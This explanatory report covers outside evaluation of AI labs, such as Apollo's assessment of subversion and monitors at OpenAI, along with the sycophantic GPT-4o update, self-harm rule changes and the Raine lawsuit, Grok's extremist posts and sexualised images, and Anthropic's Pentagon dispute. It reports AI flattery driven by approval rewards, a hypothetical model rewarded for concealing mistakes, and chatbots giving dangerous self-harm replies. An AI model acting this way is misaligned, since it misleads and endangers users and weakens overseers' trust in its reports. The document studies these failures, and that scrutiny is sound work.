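Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limits, including questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold material from Apollo merely because it could make the company look bad.

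As a hypothetical example, suppose Apollo found that one group of training tasks had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes in 3% of attempts. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the tasks, the 3% figure and the quotations from the model's reasoning if these would reveal how OpenAI trains its models. It could not ask Apollo to remove the conclusion that training had rewarded concealment just because that conclusion was embarrassing. If Apollo removed evidence, it could say so and explain how the removal affected its conclusion and readers' ability to assess it.

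The word "simply" is a problem because the same passage can be both confidential and embarrassing, and a company that wants to hide it because it is embarrassing can cite confidentiality. Apollo would probably notice if OpenAI objected to the details of every bad result and allowed the details of good ones, but one doubtful redaction would be hard to contest. Press accounts do not mention a neutral person who could read the full text and settle such a disagreement. Apollo's main recourse is to tell readers how the redaction affected the report.

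This is still better than the terms of METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which did not let the researchers disclose redactions on their own. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report from the review and the public got a broad summary. The researchers had to work with an escort and on devices that never left the building.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

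For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could check the monitor's logs and, if they showed the gap, report it using them as evidence. Without access to the logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not publish the engineer's remark, but it could write that OpenAI had declined to attest to information about the monitor and that Apollo therefore could not conclude that models had attempted no subversion during internal use.

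The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. It also discourages OpenAI from refusing to attest, because readers may assume the worst if it does. But they won't know whether the company refused because the engineer was wrong, because nobody could confirm the story, or because it was true and damaging. And if only a few people knew the fact, Apollo may reveal its source by asking for an attestation.

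### The two companies side by side

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with OpenAI's agreements, mainly the one with Apollo. "Not reported" marks terms missing from press accounts, though the parties may have stated some of them in their own announcements. The Anthropic terms come from the company's own description.

| Term | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (Apollo, unless another is named) |
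|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods; one training run for METR |
| Team and length of stay | Six people; length not reported | Six people for four months; not reported for the other three |
| Payment | No fee; free access and tokens | No fee for METR; not reported for the other three |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | Not reported | By OpenAI in many cases |
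| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Internal messages | Not reported separately; internal tools roughly match those of the risk teams | No Slack access for any of the four, according to Von Arx |
| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
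| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What employees say | No special rule reported | Needs an attestation or independent confirmation |
| Disputes | METR can object in public; no arbitrator reported | Apollo can explain the effect in public; no arbitrator reported |
| Possible conflicts of interest | METR's reliance on continued access; Accenture's sales work, in Faculty's case | Reliance on continued access; the reported takeover interest, in Goodfire's case |

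The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because it sets the company's best terms against OpenAI's. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI. OpenAI has also announced four assessors at once, which is closer to the letter's request for several groups, although the signatories wanted them all to have the same access. METR is the only evaluator with a publicly described agreement at both companies, so its reports may eventually show how much the different terms matter.

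### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Von Arx objected that someone who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues, and could not use Slack, would hardly be an employee. Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not decide much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

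Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with choosing credible partners for valuable work when nobody was forcing it to, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was backing away from that pledge, and hoped he was wrong.

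Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned to help establish best practices. OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

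OpenAI had examples to work from, although there was no agreed standard in November and a company has reason to try out an arrangement before it opens more of its systems. The evaluators' letter had appeared in September, and in October METR had proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic had announced its terms with METR a month before OpenAI's agreements. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain the gap between the pledge and the contracts, because "employee-like" can be judged against what employees can do, and most can talk to their colleagues without asking the company first.

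The critics and OpenAI could both be right, because a limited pilot can lead to broader access. Apollo calls its project a first step towards more access and disclosure. OpenAI has not given a date for adding interviews or messages, at least in its statements to the press, and evaluators have little power to set one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR in September that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

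### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Evaluators learn little from interviews if employees are afraid to talk, even when a contract permits the interviews. This became a practical concern when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026.

The three were Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the August proposal against designs that hide a model's reasoning, and two colleagues, Korbak and Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Hindustan Times carried the *Wall Street Journal*'s report under a headline that attributes the loss of their jobs to chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

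Neither OpenAI's accusation nor the suspicion that it punished the researchers for pressing a safety concern has been proven. Outsiders can't assess the accusation without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom and under which rules. The order of events is weak evidence of punishment, because staff who campaign on a confidential subject are also more likely than others to break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the proposal's aim, which counts against the suspicion, although they may not have been the ones who decided on any dismissal. Even if the three did break a rule, their concern about opaque models could still be valid.

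The dismissals could affect embedded evaluation even if OpenAI's account is correct. Most employees have not seen the evidence, but they know that three colleagues who worked on a safety proposal lost their jobs in a dispute over information, and that evaluators will ask about equally sensitive matters. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may say nothing. The rule about unapproved staff makes this more likely, because an employee who contacts Apollo on their own initiative can expect OpenAI to hear about it before any substantive discussion.

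Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five employees know about a fault and each independently has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the total falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If only one person knows, it falls from 50% to 10%. In reality, the five would probably react to the same news in the same way, so the evaluator could not rely on one of them speaking up if the others stayed silent.

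OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality. If it couldn't trust its staff with secrets, it would probably share less internally, and evaluators would then learn less too. Its list of approved employees may even help evaluators, since people on it know they have permission to talk. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff could give the same assurance to a much larger group. But permission doesn't protect an employee who says something damaging if a manager is listening or can find out later. This is the argument for the private interviews METR proposed in October, in which the company would know that a conversation took place but not what the employee said.

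## How ChatGPT's safeguards changed after release

Apollo's researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, but the company changes ChatGPT all year round. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year, all under the same name. Since then it has made ChatGPT more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. Lawsuits, bad press and the wish for more daily users put pressure on the company, but people often dispute how much each mattered.

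### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that most ChatGPT users got by default. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

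Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The post-mortem traces the problem partly to a change in training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

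Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The two answers score the same when user approval makes up a third of the total.

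### Why OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

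According to the post-mortem, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal test results, but ignoring such a specific warning is harder to excuse than ignoring testers' vague doubts.

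OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the update had gone wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but not all of it. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman also wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

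The evidence that OpenAI's interest in growth affected the launch is fairly strong, because employees described how the company used the return rate and OpenAI confirmed that the trial results decided the matter. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said a high return rate shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", but people may also return because they depend on it too much. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

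### What the rules on self-harm said

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for ChatGPT's behaviour in the Model Spec, which staff use as a guide when creating training examples. Before the Model Spec, OpenAI had guidelines dated July 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that, under these guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to decline inappropriate requests. The table compares them with three versions of the Model Spec.

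| Date | Rule on self-harm | Rule on continuing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | None in the passage that the Raine lawsuit quotes |
| May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Same ban, in a different section | "should never change or quit the conversation" |
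| October 2025 | Same ban, extended to delusions, mania and indirect signs of suicidal intent | Same as in February |

The wording of OpenAI's guidelines changed most in May 2024. The old guidelines had suggested a refusal such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) instead told ChatGPT to let people talking about their mental health feel "heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and point them to crisis services. The document also banned encouraging self-harm. This ban was a rule that users could not override, and it ranked above the instruction to stay in the conversation, which was a default.

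The February 2025 revision introduced a list of disallowed content that did not mention self-harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the ban under a different heading, "Take extra care in risky situations", with a sample answer that refuses to describe suicide methods and gives a crisis number. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explained the revision as a commitment to customisation and to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with safeguards against real harm still in place.

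### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. They allege that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a farewell note. According to Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

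In October 2025, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a *First Amended Complaint* alleging that OpenAI weakened its self-harm safeguards twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. In their press summary, *News Alert* (2025), the lawyers said the allegation changed their legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

The dated documents support only part of this account. OpenAI did replace an instruction to refuse with one to keep talking, and left self-harm off the February list. But the lawyers' summary also claims that OpenAI reduced its ban on encouraging self-harm to advice to take care, when the February text still used the words "must not". Time reported both the omission and that the ban remained. According to the complaint, the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. But the guidelines covered requests for content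 that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which does not clearly include a user who says he feels suicidal.

The family still objects to the instruction never to quit, and wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI's February document instead treats a sudden change of subject as a violation. Ending the conversation could leave someone in crisis alone, but continuing it for hours could strengthen their reliance on a chatbot. As a third option, a group of clinicians suggested in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, then direct the user to a person or a crisis line.

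It is also unclear how much the Model Spec affected the answers Raine received. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the document in its current form. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that the models in use did "not yet fully reflect" it. The lawyers point out that Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and that the share with self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. They attribute these increases to the February revision. But OpenAI also released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in late March, and a worsening crisis could have led him to use ChatGPT more. The later version that caused the outcry cannot have affected him, because it appeared two weeks after his death.

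The alleged motive is even harder to establish. The complaint relies mainly on timing, such as OpenAI publishing the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o. Employees have described how daily use influenced the April 2025 launch, but the complaint quotes no internal message linking the self-harm wording to engagement. The family can seek drafts and staff discussions through the court, and these could show why OpenAI changed the wording.

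After the amended complaint, OpenAI declined to comment on specifics but said that it continuously refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. By then OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. The complaint and the answer are each side's account, and neither establishes what caused Raine's death or why OpenAI changed its rules.

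### The tightening of late 2025

OpenAI had started to make ChatGPT more cautious before the Raines sued. In early August 2025, it replaced the default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, worked with a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

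On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI said in a post that it had trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with self-harm and to direct users to crisis lines, and that classifiers blocked answers that went against this training. It also admitted that the training can "degrade" in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might mention a crisis line at first but give a dangerous answer many messages later.

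The company made several changes over the following months:

- *Routing.* In September, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to a more cautious model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users noticed and objected. OpenAI had announced the plan, so this was not secret substitution, but an evaluator who sent distressing prompts to GPT-4o could no longer assume that GPT-4o would answer.
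- *Parental controls.* Later that month, OpenAI let parents link their account to a teenager's and restrict how ChatGPT behaves. Parents have to find and switch on the controls, and a *Washington Post* reporter got around them within minutes. Edelson PC alleges that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that parents can get alerts if a child indicates plans for self-harm.
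- *Wider self-harm rules.* In October, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told ChatGPT to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent and not to reinforce delusions. The instruction never to quit the conversation stayed.
- *Rules for teenagers.* In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. OpenAI said that its protections for teenagers cover self-harm, romantic or sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.
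- *Age prediction.* In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from account information and patterns of use, such as the times of day when they are active. If the system judges that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections, and an adult can remove them by proving their age.

Age prediction can mistake an adult for a teenager, which is annoying and may push the person to hand over a photo or identity document. It can also mistake a teenager for an adult, which removes protections without anyone noticing. OpenAI controls the threshold for treating a user as a teenager, and adjusting it to make one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Outsiders cannot measure either error rate properly without a large group of users whose real ages they know.

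### The relaxation for adults

OpenAI was considering looser rules at the same time. In 2021, it had banned other companies from using its models for adult content, after concerns about people who formed attachments to Replika, a companion chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that in February 2025 the company reopened the question of allowing adult content. The October 2025 Model Spec still barred erotica by default but said OpenAI was exploring how to allow it for adults.

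On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company had since mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax most restrictions. Users would be able to choose a friendlier personality, more like GPT-4o's, and verified adults would get access to erotica in December. He added that OpenAI was not doing this to maximise usage.

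That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore under commercial pressure when it announced the relaxation, but the memo may not have caused that decision. Many adults had complained about GPT-5's colder manner, and OpenAI could have been responding for their benefit as well as its own.

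OpenAI introduced the choice of personalities but missed its December date for erotica. It first postponed the adult mode to early 2026, then put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported. It had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, despite protests from users who were attached to it. In March, OpenAI wrote that it intended to optimise the model's answers to benefit users, not to raise revenue or to keep users on the site when that doesn't benefit them. An outsider would need to see the reward signals and their weights to check this.

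### The changes side by side

The table lists the main changes and the pressure behind each, though timing alone is weak evidence that a pressure caused a change. "Looser" and "tighter" describe the intended or immediate effect on ChatGPT's caution.

| Date | Layer and change | Direction | Pressure | Evidence for the pressure | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Training rules: keep talking to users in distress | Disputed | Engagement, as alleged | Timing, in the complaint | OpenAI published the rules |
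| February 2025 | Training rules: self-harm left off the disallowed list | Disputed | Fewer restrictions, as stated; engagement, as alleged | OpenAI's announcement; timing, in the complaint | OpenAI published the rules |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Training: sycophantic GPT-4o update | Looser | Daily use | Employee interviews; OpenAI's post-mortem | Users noticed |
| 27–29 April 2025 | System prompt, then model version: rollback | Tighter | User complaints | OpenAI's post-mortem | OpenAI announced it |
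| August 2025 | Training: GPT-5 becomes the default | Tighter | Reports of users in crisis | Employee interviews | Launch announcement and outside tests |
| September 2025 | Classifiers and account settings: routing and parental controls | Tighter | The Raine lawsuit and press coverage | Timing; the suit had demanded parental controls | Announcements; users also noticed the routing |
| October 2025 | Training rules: delusions and indirect signs of risk | Tighter | Reports of users in crisis; lawsuits | Timing | OpenAI published the rules |
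| October 2025 | Usage terms and training: adult content announced, later shelved | Looser | User complaints; competition | Altman's post; employees' accounts of the Code Orange | Altman's post; press reports |
| December 2025 | Training rules: principles for under-18s | Tighter | Concern about teenagers' safety | OpenAI's statements; timing | OpenAI published the rules |
| January 2026 | Classifier: age prediction | Tighter for suspected teenagers | Lawsuits; the planned adult mode | Altman's post; timing | OpenAI announced it |

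OpenAI announced most of these changes itself, but it later admitted that it had not properly announced the GPT-4o update that caused the most immediate trouble. Altman had posted on X that the update improved the model's "intelligence and personality", but OpenAI acknowledged that its release notes did not include enough detail about what had changed.

### What a test at launch would have missed

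In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Even a perfect evaluation from the model's launch in May 2024 would then have described a version that most users no longer had. The updated version was in general use for only about four days, less time than many outside evaluations need.

Repeating the launch test after each update would have helped only if the test measured sycophancy. None of OpenAI's own tests tracked it in April, so their results looked good. A tester without special access could have detected it, for example by asking ChatGPT's opinion of the same bad business plans every week and counting how often it praised them. But the tester would have needed OpenAI's training records to find the cause.

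Short tests can also miss faults that appear in long conversations. The complaint cites figures that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer 100% of the time on single prompts that asked for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts.

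Rare failures add up even if a model's safeguards don't degrade. Suppose each answer a model gives has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The model would get a perfect score on a test of 100 prompts about 90% of the time. But someone who sent it 300 messages a day would have a 26% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer on a given day, and a 95% chance over ten days.

A user trial has a similar weakness, because serious harm affects a small share of users. After the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If an update raised that rate by half, to 0.105%, OpenAI would expect about ten or eleven cases instead of seven in a trial with 10,000 users, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need about 112,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting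 the increase. It would also have to look for such cases, and in spring 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### The case for changing safeguards quickly

A developer must be able to correct a faulty safeguard quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had needed a 20-business-day outside evaluation before changing the system prompt, those people would have had the sycophantic version for another month.

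Overcautious safeguards can do harm too. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide may turn away a worried parent, a nurse or someone ready to ask for help. OpenAI's rules also count refusing a factual question about sex as a mistake. A company that discovers such refusals has a good reason to loosen its rules, so loosening them does not prove that it has put growth ahead of safety.

Developers could be allowed to tighten safeguards immediately but required to get outside review before loosening them. It can be hard to agree on which changes count as loosening, however. The Raines' lawyers regard the instruction in the self-harm rules to stay in the conversation as a weaker safeguard, while OpenAI presents it as better support for people in distress. A developer would probably describe any change it wanted to make quickly as a tightening.

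OpenAI could publish a dated record of each change without slowing anyone down. After the April episode, it promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the test results are good. To be useful, an entry for the April update would have had to disclose that OpenAI had added a reward for user approval, had no test for sycophancy and had overruled some of its testers. An outside evaluator could then have tested for sycophancy on the day of the update's release.

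## Government pressure on Grok and Claude

Users, lawsuits and competitors pushed OpenAI to change ChatGPT's safeguards. Governments have stronger tools, since they can fine a company, block its product or stop their own contractors from using it. Regulators in Europe and Asia wanted Elon Musk's company xAI to tighten the safeguards on its chatbot, Grok, while the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to remove two limits on the use of Claude.

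### Grok's system prompt in July 2025

Besides its own app and website, Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns, where users can ask it questions in posts. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Outsiders knew about the line because xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May. On 8 July, Grok's account praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

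Four days later, xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said that an update to the software around the model had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it answered, so it echoed extremist users. The explanation is plausible, but only xAI had the records needed to check it or to work out whether the published line had also contributed. If xAI is right, the published prompt did not contain all the instructions Grok was following.

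Governments had little to do with this correction. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked that week because they insulted President Erdoğan. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the European Commission sent X questions about the antisemitic posts on 19 September. xAI had changed the prompt more than two months earlier.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

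In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would alter photos of real people on request, for example by putting a woman in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the results publicly. The victims included celebrities, ordinary users and children. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

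The *Times* estimated how many were sexual by running 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. At those rates, Grok would have made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

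The figure for children depends on only 101 pictures. Its 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000 covers only sampling error, not mistakes about age. The CCDH also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so its 3 million includes some that were probably legal and some, like Musk's, that the subject did not mind. Neither estimate covers pictures that users made privately in Grok's app.

Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok posted in public, but X has tried to limit this kind of research. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over data it had collected from X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for blocking researchers' access to public data.

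### What regulators did and what xAI restricted

When journalists first asked about the images, the only reply was "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California announced its own two days later. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that three Democratic senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

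The table lists the restrictions. The dates for the first two come from Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, although Conger and colleagues put the first a day earlier. The last two come from Ofcom, which negotiated with the company, now called SpaceXAI.

| Date | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users can create images through Grok's X account | Paying users could still undress people |
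| 14 January | Grok's X account no longer edits photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users; X also blocks such images in places where they are illegal | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X; sexual images made privately in the app and on the website |
| Early 2026 | The separate Grok service blocks images of real people in revealing clothing | Reporters still obtained sexualised images in some tests |
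| By October | Users in the UK cannot make or view pornographic images on the separate service, or have sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots | Ofcom describes these limits only for the UK |

Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website, which seems to conflict with Ofcom's account. xAI may have extended the limits to the app and website later, or only in some countries.

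### Whether the restrictions worked

The limit to paying users greatly reduced the number of images on X, and after 14 January Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis. But Grok still produced sexualized images in other tests. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for such images and often told it that the subject had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round, including 31 in which the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%).

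With so few prompts, the drop between the two rounds could be due to chance. The reporters wrote the prompts to imitate abuse, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests succeeded. But systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which suggests xAI could have blocked them too.

Some old images also stayed online. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

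### The investigations by late 2026

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to find out whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act is the EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. A Commission official told reporters that X's new measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

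The case was still undecided in early December. Legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Act assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X in effect chose what its own safety assessment covered, much as OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face inquiry. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok, but the Commission has not yet ruled on this.

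Ofcom's case was also open at its last update, on 14 October. The regulator can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports a fault that outsiders had missed, which the regulator found by using its legal powers to demand information. Some accounts could get past X's age checks for pornography, a problem not directly related to the Grok images. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content.

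When Ofcom opened the case, it could not investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. The EU has since passed a more specific rule that took effect in December 2026 and bans AI tools that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

### The limits Anthropic refused to drop

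Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a later court opinion.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In his public statement that day, Amodei said the department had threatened to drop Claude and declare the company a supply chain risk. He said it had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, which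 lets the president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the department was describing Claude as both a danger and essential to national security.

Hegseth publicly announced the supply chain designation on 27 February and signed the formal decision on 3 March. According to CGTN (2026), the US government had never before publicly given the label to an American company. It stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

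#### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The extracts it published allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models only on cloud servers and keeps control of its own safety software. After criticism, it added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

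OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limits later by changing its policy. But the department's existing policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright, so OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. Outsiders also cannot check how the extracts fit with the rest of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

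### Two designations and two rulings

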